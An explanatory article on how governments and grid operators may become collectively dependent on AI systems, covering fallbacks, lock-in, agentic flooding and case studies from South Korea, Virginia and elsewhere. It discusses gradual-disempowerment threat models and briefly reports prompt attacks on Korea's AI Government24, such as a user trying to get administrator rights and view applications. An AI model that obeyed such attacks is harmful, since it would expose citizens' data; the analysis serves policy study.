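# Collective dependence on AI for government services and power grids

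## What does it mean for a society to depend on AI agents?

Collective dependence on AI means that many organisations can no longer do without the same kind of AI system, or the same few suppliers. The main worry is about public services and infrastructure, because an interruption there soon hurts people who had no say in choosing the system. Governments and grid operators adopt AI mainly to cut costs and speed up service, and each decision may be sensible.

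Two benefits offices that use the same AI system to process claims can look the same to a visitor on a normal day but depend on the system to different degrees. In the first, the caseworkers who handled claims before the system arrived still work there, the old forms are up to date, and the staff process a week of claims by hand once a year. If the system failed, the office would be slower, but people would still get their money. The second office got equally good results from the system and then dismissed the caseworkers who knew the old procedure. If the system failed there, the office would have to hire and train new people and work out again how to judge a claim.

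The first office *relies* on its system because it uses it for a task but still has another way of doing the task ready. The second *depends* on its system because it can no longer stop using it without losing the service or facing major expense or disruption. They differ in their *fallback*, meaning the staff, tools and procedures that can deliver the service when the AI system is unavailable. Dependence becomes *collective* when many organisations depend on the same kind of system or the same few suppliers at once. It matters most for *essential functions*, the services whose loss soon harms large numbers of people, such as electricity or benefit payments.

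An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, with little human direction of each step. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when people specify less of its behaviour in advance, when its behaviour is more goal-directed, when it affects the world more directly, and when it can pursue its goals over a longer period. A language model that can plan a holiday, book it and send the emails has a good deal more agency than an image classifier, which has very little because it only labels pictures.

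A society can become dependent on AI without anyone trusting it too much, though the two problems are easy to confuse. A caseworker who accepts every suggestion on the screen, including the bad ones, has a problem of judgement that training might fix. But even if every caseworker in the country knew the system's error rate exactly, the country could still be unable to pay benefits without it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, has separate entries for overreliance by users, the handing over of key decisions, and the concentration of power around the owners of AI systems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) also discusses a user's relationship with an assistant separately from the effects of assistants on society. Chan and colleagues discuss both problems in a single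 paragraph, which makes them easy to confuse.

Dependence is not bad in itself. Cities depend on water mains, and hardly anyone keeps a working well as a backup. A benefits office may likewise be right to rely on AI even if it could never go back to paper ledgers. That depends on how likely the system is to fail, who controls it, and what happens to people while it is down.

### Four degrees of delegation

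Organisations hand over work to software in different amounts, and it helps to distinguish four.

At the lowest degree of dependence, the system informs a person's decision by gathering records, flagging a missing document or setting a deadline. Even this can matter a lot. In a commentary for CT Mirror (2026), a critic of Connecticut's benefits platform argues that its alerts, deadlines and demands for verification shape a case before any worker speaks to the person concerned. The commentary offers no measurements, but its claim is plausible, because whoever decides what reaches a caseworker's screen has some influence over what the caseworker does.

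Criminal justice in the UK provides more examples. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022) surveys the software in use there, drawing on government websites, press reports, freedom of information requests and conversations with police officers. Many of the 43 police forces in England and Wales use STORM to record incidents and manage the first response, and several keep their crime records in Niche RMS. Both systems hold information that officers use to make decisions about people, but neither makes those decisions itself.

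At the next degree of dependence, the system recommends what to do. Kent Police built a tool named EBIT for minor assaults and public order offences. The user answers eight questions, a statistical model estimates whether the police could solve the case, and the tool suggests investigating further, closing the case until new evidence turns up, or passing it to a supervisor. Similarly, the prison service uses software to suggest a security category for each new prisoner, which staff review and may change.

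At the next degree, the system acts unless a person objects. A benefits system might schedule a cut in someone's payment for Friday and make it unless a caseworker intervenes first. The caseworker has the same formal power as before, but doing nothing now approves the cut, so a busy week in the office changes what happens to claimants.

At the highest degree, the system decides claims and makes payments unattended, and people learn about its work later, from totals or complaints. Zilka and colleagues point out that legal safeguards in the UK and the EU stop police from basing decisions entirely on automated predictions of risk, so such tools should stay at the lower degrees.

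Dependence can arise even at the lower degrees, where a system only provides information, because it is determined by the state of the fallback, which can decay while the system is in use. If a platform holds the only usable copy of the case files, an office full of experienced caseworkers can do very little without it. Other software may also need the same files. West Yorkshire Police, for example, uses a program that scores how likely a person is to reoffend, drawing on data from both STORM and Niche RMS. Without the record system, the score would be unavailable or at least out of date.

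Tools that only make recommendations weaken the human fallback in a different way. Officials often describe them as advisory, with a human making the final decision. Zilka and colleagues argue that this helps only where practitioners can check or challenge the advice, and that often they cannot. The prison tool, for example, bases its suggestion on intelligence reports that staff cannot easily verify, so a prison officer who disagrees has little basis for challenging it. The officer still signs the decision, but it is unclear how he or she would reach one without the tool.

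When an AI system acts unless someone objects, the fallback requires people who can recognise a wrong payment and have time to look for one. When it acts unattended, nobody practises the task daily. Dependence probably develops faster at these higher degrees of autonomy, but it isn't automatic. An office can easily give up an agent that books appointments without supervision if it still has a receptionist and a telephone.

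Organisations sometimes stop using AI tools they have adopted. Kent Police and London's Metropolitan Police both deployed PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, and later abandoned it. Zilka and colleagues add that police forces have tried and dropped many other tools, usually without publishing what they learned. The police relied on these tools but did not depend on them, because they could still send out patrols without predictions, as they always had.

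### The claim and its four citations

The phrase "collective dependence" comes from a short passage in Chan and colleagues' paper, which doesn't define it. The passage begins with individual users and institutions, who may turn to agents even for high-stakes work, such as dealing with courts or banks, because human alternatives like hiring a lawyer become slow and expensive by comparison. The agents may then malfunction because of a design flaw or an attack, and a user without expertise may not notice. Even a user who notices may hesitate to stop the agent if stopping it would cause further failures or give a competitor an advantage.

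Chan and colleagues write that profit and efficiency motives may lead to collective dependence on AI agents for essential functions, such as government services and the operation of essential infrastructure. They argue that the companies providing access to the agents would then hold substantial power, and that a malfunction could have society-wide effects. At a minimum, they want societies to have information about how much they rely on AI agents and whether that reliance is justified. Most of the rest of their paper is about ways to get this information, including identifiers for agents and logs of their activity.

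The word "may" makes this a forecast. The reason given for it is good, since saving money is the kind of motive that leads an office to dismiss staff it no longer seems to need. To support it, Chan and colleagues cite four works, two on government services and two on infrastructure.

The first is a magazine report by de la Garza (2020), *States' Automated Systems Are Trapping Citizens in Bureaucratic Nightmares*, on software that US states use to run benefits. It supports the part about motive quite well. States and cities under budget pressure bought these systems to cut costs, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned of governments "throwing away expertise" in favour of automation. The report's evidence on whether governments can go back is mixed. Michigan returned to making fraud decisions by hand after its system wrongly accused around 40,000 people. Idaho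 had more trouble replacing a faulty formula that set care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. A 2017 settlement required a new system by 2020, but in April 2020 the state asked the court for an extension until 2024. The delay shows that getting rid of a bad system can take years, but it doesn't prove that staff had forgotten how to set a budget, since Idaho said it needed the time to design the replacement with the people affected. None of this software was an AI agent in Chan and colleagues' sense of a system that pursues long-term goals with little instruction.

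The second citation, a UK survey, supports a claim about extent. Zilka and colleagues found algorithmic aids at almost every decision point in the criminal justice process they describe. One exception was the Crown Prosecution Service, whose prosecutors decided without such aids whether to charge a suspect. However, the survey is a list of examples, and some of the tools may no longer be in use. It describes what the tools do, but not what would happen to a police force or prison that lost one.

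For infrastructure, Chan and colleagues cite two papers. The first, *PowerGridworld* by Biagioni, Zhang and colleagues (2021), presents a software package for building simulated power systems in which agents can learn. It includes two small case studies, neither on a real grid. The second is *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* by Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022). That team used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, to control the hot plasma inside an experimental fusion device. The conference abstract of the same title reports successful tests on the real device. The result shows that a learned controller can run demanding physical equipment, but the device does not supply electricity to households.

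The two works on government describe software that public bodies use, most of which isn't an agent, while the two on infrastructure describe learned agents that no public service relied on. None of the four measures collective dependence, so they don't show that societies already depend on AI agents. But citations for a sentence about what may happen need only show that its parts are plausible, and these do.

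### Three questions that test for dependence

Measuring dependence would mean going to particular services and asking three questions.

The first is what stops if the system is withdrawn. Sometimes very little does, as seems to have been the case with PredPol. The effect can also be larger than expected, because one system's output feeds another. Zilka and colleagues give an example of this link that involves no outage. The risk scores that courts see often count a person's past arrests, so a policing tool that changes who gets arrested can make those scores less reliable without anyone noticing. An inventory that looked at each tool separately would miss this.

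The time it takes to restore a service has to be compared with how long people can go without it. Someone who lives on benefits and has no savings may get through a week when the payment is late, whereas supply and demand on a power grid have to match from moment to moment. A fallback that needs three days to start might therefore be adequate for a benefits office but useless in a grid control room. Restoration also has to return the service to something like its normal volume, and two retired caseworkers who remember the rules cannot process a city's claims.

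The last question is how many others would lose the same system at the same time, since this is what makes dependence collective. A supplier's customer list is not enough to answer it. Several police forces use Niche RMS, but if each runs its own copy, a crash in one need not affect the others. By contrast, the government paid hundreds of millions of pounds for the Common Platform, a single case management system for prosecutors and courts, and expected every Crown and magistrates' court in England and Wales to use it for criminal hearings by the end of 2021. It is more a filing system than an AI, but if it went down, courts across both countries could lose it at the same time. Nobody outside government could have counted the shared systems across all criminal justice software in 2022, as Zilka and colleagues knew of no complete list of the tools in use.

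## Why would organisations that each save money end up dependent together?

Organisations can become collectively dependent on AI without any of them making a mistake. Each can work out its own costs correctly and save money by no longer paying for what it has stopped using, while most of the harm from a shared outage falls on people outside the organisation. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, compares this to the 2008 financial crisis, which no single bank caused because it grew out of decisions by many institutions.

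### How a fallback disappears

Suppose a benefits office buys an AI system that checks applications more cheaply than its clerks can. In the first year the office keeps most of the clerks, partly because the managers don't yet trust the system, so it saves little. To get the rest of the saving, it has to let the clerks go.

The pressure to automate differs between firms and public bodies. A firm keeps the money it saves, and if a competitor automates first and lowers its prices, the firm may have to follow to keep its customers. A benefits agency has no competitor and often can't keep what it saves, but someone else sets its budget. If the finance ministry has already deducted the expected savings from next year's budget, the agency must make those savings even if the system turns out worse than promised. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) point out in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government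 Services* that many public services run close to capacity, in some cases because the law requires them to keep overheads low.

A firm can sometimes make money from its fallback by charging customers extra for guaranteed service during an outage. A benefits agency can't charge claimants for that, so it will keep its fallback only if whoever sets its budget pays for it.

In a year without an outage, a fallback looks like waste to both firms and agencies. An office has to pay clerks to practise the old procedure, though the practice doesn't help it settle more claims. A manager who defends the clerks is asking for money now to guard against an outage that will probably not happen during that manager's time in the job.

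When the clerks leave, the office loses much of what they knew. It may keep the manual, but a newcomer can't learn from it how to judge the income of a plumber who earns a lot in March and nothing in April, and it goes out of date whenever the law changes. New recruits learn to work with the system instead. To go back to using clerks, the office would have to pay to rebuild their knowledge while still paying for the system.

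### An illustration with ten public bodies

In this example with invented numbers, ten public bodies use the same AI system, and each can save 10 a year by cutting its fallback. Every year there is a 5% chance of an outage that hits all ten at once. An outage costs each body without a fallback 100, or an expected 5 a year. Each body would save more than it expects to lose, so all ten cut their fallbacks.

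The outage also harms the public. If *k* bodies have cut their fallbacks, assume this harm is 30*k*², so it is 30 when one body has cut and 3,000 when all ten have. The harm is squared on the assumption that failures make each other worse. For example, a family whose housing payment is late may get emergency help from another office, unless that office is down too. With a 5% chance of an outage, the expected harm to the public is 1.5*k*² a year. The bodies that cut gain 5*k* together, so the net gain to society is 5*k* − 1.5*k*².

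| Bodies that cut | Yearly gain to the bodies | Expected yearly harm to the public | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| 10 | 50 | 150 | −100 |

Society does best if two bodies cut their fallbacks and the other eight keep theirs. The third body gains 5 by cutting, but it raises the expected harm to the public by 7.5, which doesn't appear in its accounts. Every later body has the same incentive, so all ten cut and the yearly loss reaches 100.

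The result depends heavily on the outage being shared. If the ten bodies used ten separate systems, each with its own 5% chance of failing, several would rarely fail in the same year. With harm still rising with the square of the number that fail, the expected harm with all ten fallbacks gone would drop from 150 to about 22, and society would gain about 28 a year from the cuts. The harm drops only because the bodies are less likely to fail together, since each body's own risk is unchanged.

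This result also depends on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of bodies without a fallback. If an outage instead harmed the public by a flat 30 for each such body, it would be best for all ten to cut their fallbacks, with a net gain of 35. Nobody has measured how the harm from lost public services grows as more of them fail at once, so the square is a guess, though a reasonable one for services that stand in for each other.

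The bad result also depends on how likely an outage is. Each body cuts its fallback if the yearly chance is below 10%, but if the chance is above 2.5%, society ends up worse off than if nobody had cut. Between 2.5% and 10%, decisions that are sensible for each body therefore leave society worse off. At 1%, it would be best for all ten to cut.

Finally, the bodies in the illustration compare only expected costs. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, explain that this ignores how widely the possible outcomes vary, and that most people are at least somewhat risk averse and give extra weight to the worst case. A body that weighted the outage at more than twice its expected cost would keep its fallback. But an official who cuts the fallback and leaves after four years will probably see only the savings, because with a 5% yearly chance of an outage,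 there is an 81% chance that none happens in that time.

### Lock-in

*Lock-in* occurs when leaving a system or supplier costs so much that the user stays even though a better choice exists. Suppose a rival system would cost an agency $5 million a year less than its present one, but switching would cost $40 million. The agency would need eight years to recover that money, so it will stay if it plans only four years ahead. Knowing this, its present supplier can raise the price, as long as switching still wouldn't pay off within four years.

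Changing systems can be expensive for several reasons. The case files may be in a format that only the present system reads well, other programs may draw on them, and the staff know only the present system. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, study the problem with principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party (the principal) hands a task to a person, company or machine (the agent) that it can't fully watch. In the usual version, the principal sets the terms and the agent accepts or rejects them. Wuttke and colleagues argue that governments buying AI often lack this power because vendors and existing infrastructure limit what they can ask for. Once the system has replaced the expert staff, a government also finds it hard to renegotiate or take the task back.

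An agency can be locked in to a supplier, to AI in general, or to both. If a law made every supplier hand over the case files in a common format, the agency could switch companies easily and its supplier would lose most of its power over the price. But the agency would still have no caseworkers, and a flaw shared by all the systems on the market could still stop the payments it makes.

Lock-in is worse because evidence of harm tends to arrive late. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. This is often called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge. CeSIA makes a similar point about AI, adding that there is no clear line between helpful influence and dangerous dependence. In the illustration, there is a 60% chance that ten years pass without an outage, in which case the next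 eight cuts would look as successful as the first two.

The dilemma has limits, because people can foresee some harms. An office can switch the system off for a day to find out whether its staff could cope with an outage.

### How people react when they read about dependence

Voters could in principle stop the process, since governments answer to them. Wuttke and colleagues tested how people in the UK react to descriptions of governments that use AI. From an online panel, they recruited a sample that resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198 people. Each person read three short descriptions, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions, each randomly chosen from five versions. One version described human officials doing the work. Another described an AI system doing it faster and more cheaply. The other three repeated these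 benefits but each added a different problem: the state had become dependent on the system, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it reached them.

Reading only about the benefits raised people's trust in government from 3.2 to 3.7 and their feeling of lost control from 4.1 to 4.5, both on seven-point scales. When the description added dependence, trust fell to 2.7 and the feeling of lost control rose to 5.4. The share of people above the midpoint on lost control rose from 45% with human officials to 82% with a government dependent on AI. For each of the three problems, around two thirds or more of the people who read about it wanted the state to use less AI.

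It is less clear that dependence itself caused this. The tax and welfare versions also mentioned layoffs, errors in self-employed people's cases and an agency "at the mercy" of its system, and readers may have disliked any of these. The bail version had no layoffs. It described judges who came to defer to a risk score and new judges who got little training in making the assessment themselves. Its effects on trust and control were about as large as those of the tax version, so layoffs can't be the whole explanation. But the three problems had nearly the same effect, which suggests that many people were responding to bad news about AI in general. In the welfare case taken alone, the drop in trust after reading about dependence was too small to distinguish from chance.

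In a pre-test with 301 other people, Wuttke and colleagues asked whether the government could still function effectively without AI. As expected, reading the dependence version raised agreement that it could not, by about 1.6 points. More surprisingly, reading only about the benefits also raised agreement, by 0.8 points. Some of these readers apparently inferred from a description of a good system that the government would come to need it.

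Wuttke and colleagues call the general danger "failure by success", because early gains in efficiency can hide later problems. Their experiment measured opinions about hypothetical descriptions, so it doesn't show how often governments become locked in. If people react the same way in real life, support would be highest while they hear mostly about benefits and an agency could still turn back, and would fall only once the dependence is obvious and turning back is expensive.

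### Pressure from citizens' own AI agents

The pressure to automate can come from the public as well as from organisations and their funders. Many services rely on slow, confusing procedures to limit demand, because some people who qualify for help give up before they get it. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an AI agent whether his house's council tax band was fair. It told him that the band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested what to do next. Loosemore stopped it there, but he believes it would have gone on to collect data on floor areas and past sale prices, write an appeal and submit it, for about 12 pence. He expects governments to face far more demand than they are ready for.

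Schmitz and colleagues call this *agentic flooding*. They define it as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that puts the service under substantial strain. They count even an ordinary chatbot as an agent if it can search the web.

The search for cases covered 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries. A language model with web search proposed services that might be affected, other model runs gathered and reviewed evidence on each, and a person checked the results. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 in 11 jurisdictions met three conditions: a plausible way in which AI made requests easier or less expensive to make, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by a government source or a reputable outside source that AI use was behind the change. The last condition excluded the most candidates. Government sources attributed the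 change to AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

The method therefore records what credible people believe about a surge, without testing whether they are right. Only 25 of the cases include figures for volume over time, and in some of these the rise began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about how much of any increase AI caused. The dataset could also miss real cases, because officials can recognise a long AI-written letter more easily than a form that an agent filled in correctly.

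In almost all the cases, people use language models to write text and then submit it themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters in the German cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, AI-generated medical certificates have turned up in claims for disability benefit. Few cases yet appear to involve agents that navigate government websites on their own, as Loosemore imagined. Schmitz and colleagues think the near-term risk is highest where a successful request is worth money and a difficult procedure used to deter people, as with court claims and tax returns.

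According to the study, an operational collapse is unlikely, and the available responses would stop most floods of requests. Governments can charge fees, limit how often a person may apply, require an appointment in person, simplify the service or process requests faster. This conclusion rests on how governments dealt with earlier surges, such as mass comment campaigns, because the study didn't measure whether the responses in its own cases worked. The strain in its own cases was mostly moderate, which is consistent with the conclusion. The quickest responses, such as fees, also keep out some of the people the service exists for, especially those with little money.

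### Does flooding make agencies automate in turn?

In 21 of the 84 cases, a quarter of the total, governments brought in AI tools explicitly in response to the surge. UK planning authorities used them to analyse large numbers of public comments, and Brazil used them to detect fake certificates. Most of these tools handle one step of a process. Governments added obstacles, such as fees or access limits, in 14 cases and made small changes to the design of the service in 13. Schmitz and colleagues did not select the cases to represent public services in general, so the figures describe only this dataset.

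Pressure on agencies to automate could grow. In many places it is illegal to charge people for applying for welfare, agencies lack the money for new staff, and redesigning a service can take years. An agency that can't turn requests away or hire people to read them has a good reason to buy a system that reads them. However, many laws restrict automated decisions, and Schmitz and colleagues warn that careless use of AI could lock agencies into a provider.

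Flooding can also create dependence without anyone dismissing staff. Suppose an office's clerks can handle 1,000 claims a week by hand, and agents on the claimants' side raise the number to 2,000. The office buys an AI system to cope and keeps every clerk. If the system then fails, the clerks can handle only half the claims, even though they are as skilled as before. The manual fallback has become too small without anyone deciding to cut it, so a check on staffing levels alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

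### What happens to people whom institutions no longer need?

Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, take this argument much further. They observe that economies, states and cultures have always needed people to work, pay taxes, fight, buy and create. This need has given institutions a reason to consider human interests, beyond formal controls such as elections. If AI systems do these jobs better and more cheaply, that reason weakens. A government that draws its revenue from automated companies and runs its offices with AI has less to fear from strikes or citizens who refuse to cooperate.

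Kulveit et al. think that losses in one area could speed up losses in another. Economic power shapes politics and culture, so people who lose their economic role may find it harder to defend their political one. They argue that this could become effectively irreversible and permanently disempower humanity, an existential catastrophe in that sense, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies a version of this to a future in which AI can match people at most kinds of thinking. In that future, institutions would come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and "rationally optimize it away". The benefits office used the same reasoning to dismiss its clerks, and here it extends to the people who make the decisions. Like the paper by Kulveit et al., this one makes an argument about the future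 and contains no measurements.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) doubts that humans were ever in control of society, and expects AI to be decentralised, with many owners and plenty of checks and balances. The post argues that an individual has always been nearly powerless against a united society, but societies rarely unite against one person, and AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude against people either. The point about collusion only partly answers Kulveit et al., who don't assume that AI systems coordinate. Decentralisation is the more serious objection. In the illustration, separate systems turned a yearly loss of 100 into a gain of 28. Decentralisation would help less if many suppliers sold products built on the same underlying model.

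*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay its author labels "very rough", argues that power would probably collect in a few hands and that everyone losing it is much less likely. If machines did all the work, the income would go to the people who owned them. Heads of government and of AI companies would also keep their positions, provided their systems did what they wanted. But collective dependence doesn't require all of humanity to lose control, and Chan and colleagues' warnings included a few suppliers having great power over public services.

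The same essay argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI. In the case of dependence, that time helps if people notice the problem while they can still do the work without AI. An agency that sees trouble coming while its experienced caseworkers are still there can stop handing over their work, but if it notices five years after they left, the slow pace of the change won't have helped much.

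Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat society as passive. In his reading, Kulveit et al. include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would limit it, such as political conflict, organised resistance and changes in how people see AI. The survey by Wuttke and colleagues gives this some support, since people who read about dependence mostly wanted less AI. But saying so in a questionnaire is much easier than making a government give up a system that pays benefits on time. Resistance could slow the process or stop it in some countries, but nobody knows yet how strong it would be.

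### Where the mechanism is weaker

Many electricity companies are local monopolies with prices set by a regulator, which can give them less reason to cut staff and backups than firms in a competitive market. Under a traditional form of this regulation, prices cover the company's running costs and add a return on the money it has invested in equipment. A company that dismisses control-room staff may keep the savings only until the regulator next reviews its prices, after which they go to customers. If the regulator agrees that a backup control room is necessary, the company can earn a return on that too. The incentive to cut comes back where regulators fix prices for several years and let companies keep part of what they save. Regulation may also encourage companies to buy new systems, if these count as investment.

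Slow procurement also holds back adoption. Schmitz and colleagues describe the spread of AI in public organisations as slow and piecemeal. An agency that needs years to buy a system can watch what happens to others while its clerks stay in practice. But the same procurement rules also slow an agency that wants to leave a system. If choosing a replacement takes three years, the agency depends on the old system for at least that long.

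Liability could make organisations take account of the harm they cause to others. In the illustration, suppose the bodies without a fallback had to pay for the public's losses and split the bill equally. The third body to cut its fallback would still gain 0.5 a year, but the fourth would lose 1, so the cutting would stop at three. To stop it at two, each body would have to pay for all the additional harm its own cut causes. In practice, even the equal split would be hard to arrange. A missed rent payment and its consequences are difficult to price, and the agency, the supplier and the cloud company can each blame the others. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that AI agents may open "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can be held accountable for a harmful action. A fine on a public agency also comes out of public money, so it may hurt the people it is meant to protect.

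Refusing a better system can also do harm. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is more competent than people and really serves their interests. In Wuttke and colleagues' hypothetical welfare office, human officials took four to six weeks to process a standard application and the AI system took days. If real systems did as well, a government that rejected them to avoid dependence would keep making poor people wait weeks longer for money, to prevent an outage that might never come.

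This is a good argument for using AI, but it doesn't show that an office should dismiss everyone who could do the work without it. The ten bodies in the illustration all use the AI system from the start and choose only whether to keep a fallback as well. But keeping eight fallbacks costs 80 a year, which the bodies could otherwise spend on claimants, so it is worthwhile only if a shared outage is likely enough and harmful enough.

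## How much government work do AI systems do now?

By late 2026, AI systems answer many of the public's questions to government, find forms, gather records and send complaints to the right department. Governments describe far fewer systems that decide a person's case without an official's involvement. It is harder to find out whether offices could still do this work without AI, because governments mostly publish how much people use the systems.

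Official totals give a rough idea of the growth in government use of AI. Nearly all governments in the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries, have adopted AI, according to *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026). US federal agencies listed more than 3,000 uses of AI in their inventory for 2025, over twice as many as for 2024, while the number of federal employees fell significantly (Government Executive, *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger*, 2026).

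These totals can't show whether AI replaced the people who left, because they count every entry equally, however much work the system does. One entry may be a chatbot that a dozen people try out, and another may sort every claim an agency receives. Some of the increase may also come from agencies getting better at listing what they have. Learning how much work the systems do requires looking at particular deployments.

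### South Korea's AI Government24

Government24 is the South Korean government's website for certificates, permits and benefits. On 9 March 2026, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety added an AI assistant to it as a pilot. ZDNet Korea's *검색 대신 물어보세요…'정부24' AI 대화형 서비스 도입* gives the example of someone who has moved house and asks what to do next. The assistant works out which procedures might apply, asks a further question if the request is unclear, and suggests services. The user decides whether to apply for any of them.

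The ministry reported the assistant's results on 30 June. It had 28.48 million cumulative users in about three months and handled 30.46 million queries, according to 김, in *주민등록등본 등 AI로 신청부터 발급까지...연말부터 '대화형 민원서류 발급' 도입*. The first figure probably counts visits, because it implies barely more than one query per user and exceeds the 25 million people who use Government24, according to 김, in *AI가 정부 서비스 찾아준다…'AI 정부24' 12월 정식 개통*. About 93% of the queries were keywords, such as the name of a procedure, and only 7% were sentences, so most people used the assistant as a search box.

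The assistant made 21.10 million recommendations, and 11.58 million of them (54.9%) led to an application. Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, reports this as 54.9% of *users* applying, which is a different claim because one user can get several recommendations. Neither figure measures how much the assistant helped. Someone who types the name of a certificate probably wants that certificate anyway, so the useful comparison would be with the website's old search.

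김, in *12월부터 'AI정부24'로 대화형 민원서류 발급…"프롬프트 공격 대응도 강화*, covers the same briefing and reports that 18.7% of users gave up while waiting. People who knew exactly what they wanted, such as a land record, often left if no answer came within six seconds. About 2.6% of queries were abuse, requests for help with a crime or attempts to trick the system. One user asked it to obtain administrator rights and show recent applications. The ministry reports that its filters block such queries, that the assistant does not answer when its confidence is low, and that its answers have not yet caused any problems.

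The pilot added a channel without closing the old ones. Government24 users can still get, with one click, a document they have had before, and older people can use a simplified screen. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Launches Pilot Service* (2026) describes a second pilot, begun the same day, that lets people request certificates in the Naver or KakaoTalk app. Before that, they had to log in to Government24 or visit a community centre.

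### Virginia's regulations and permits

The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) describes a much smaller role for AI in the US state's regulatory work than PYMNTS, a business news site, does. In the PYMNTS account, the state had AI agents read through its regulations, and this shortened the wait for permits by almost 80% and uncovered savings of over $1.4 billion a year.

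The $1.4 billion is the office's estimate of what residents save each year from four years of deregulation. Governor Glenn Youngkin took office in 2022 and told agencies to cut a quarter of the requirements in their regulations. He launched the AI review only on 11 July 2025, according to the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). By then agencies had already cut or eased 26.8% of the requirements, for a claimed saving of over $1.2 billion a year, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025). They eventually cut or eased 35.7%. Even if AI produced all the later savings, it would account for roughly a seventh of the total.

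A large part of the reduction also has an ordinary explanation. The housing department accounts for about 40% of the requirements the state counts as cut, and it earned credit for a new building code that made houses cheaper to build. The code took effect in January 2024, well before the order.

The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management attributes faster permits to a public website that shows applicants where their applications are stuck and shows managers which offices are slow. The 80% cut in processing time is the office's best result, and five of the ten agencies on the website cut their times by 20% or more. Agencies turned to AI late, and by the end of Youngkin's term two departments were testing tools that check whether an application is complete. The office also considered a chatbot to tell people which permits they need, but ran out of time to launch a pilot.

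AI did some of the work on Virginia's regulations. A supplier's tool read every guidance document on the state's website and suggested shortening most of them by between 10% and 50%. Other tools looked for contradictions between regulations and statutes, or compared Virginia's rules with those of other states. Agencies then decided what to change. They had begun shortening documents by the time the governor's term ended, but the total word count was halved almost entirely by deleting whole documents that were outdated or unnecessary.

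The law required agencies to review every regulation every four years, but the office found that, before the AI tools, agencies often skipped the review or approved the rules without any real analysis. The tools therefore replaced little existing skill. Officials who review regulations only with AI, however, may never learn to do it themselves.

### Sorting claims, complaints and emergency calls

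Some systems affect people's cases more directly. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses automated tools to gather medical records, organise the evidence for disability claims and pass each claim to a member of staff. Cognizant reports that the average claim now takes about 81 days, down from 141.5, and that the department completed a record 3 million claims in its 2025 financial year. These before-and-after figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the tools. The department states that people decide the claims and that AI never denies one. Members of a House committee questioned officials closely about accuracy in April 2026.

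Two Chinese city districts have gone further in using AI to handle residents' complaints. In Beijing's Haidian district, operators used to consult a list of about 3,000 entries to decide which department should handle a complaint. An AI agent now routes over 500,000 complaints a year, or 58% of the total, with a reported accuracy above 95%. At 95%, it would send about 25,000 complaints a year to the wrong department. Operators may still route the other 42%, which would keep them in practice.

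In Baiyun, a district of Guangzhou, ten people used to sort more than 3,000 complaints a day. An AI system now does this, overseen by one person. Checking every complaint in an eight-hour day would leave that person less than ten seconds for each, so the system must act on most of them unless the supervisor notices a problem. The districts' results are available in English through Cognizant, which has a commercial interest in such projects, so they are best read as claims that have not yet been independently confirmed.

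Seoul has tried AI on a more urgent task, answering calls to 119, the emergency number. Smart City Korea (2025) describes a pilot in which an AI system takes calls when a disaster or heavy rain causes a surge. It sorts them by urgency and looks for several reports from the same area, which may be an early sign of a large disaster. A mistake could lead to a death, and specialist agencies were still checking the system's reliability. But dependence on it is low so far, because if it failed, callers would wait on hold as they did before.

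### Agents that complete transactions

The United Arab Emirates is among the countries that want AI agents to carry out a service from start to finish. Abu Dhabi has put more than 1,150 government services on a platform called TAMM, according to Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum highlights growing role of AI in public administration*. The latest version of TAMM can renew licences and arrange health appointments in the background, and can complete many other services on a person's behalf. Cognizant cites the platform's own figure of 55.5 million transactions by mid-2026, 98% of them digital. Digital transactions also include forms that people fill in themselves on a phone, so the share handled by agents could be much smaller.

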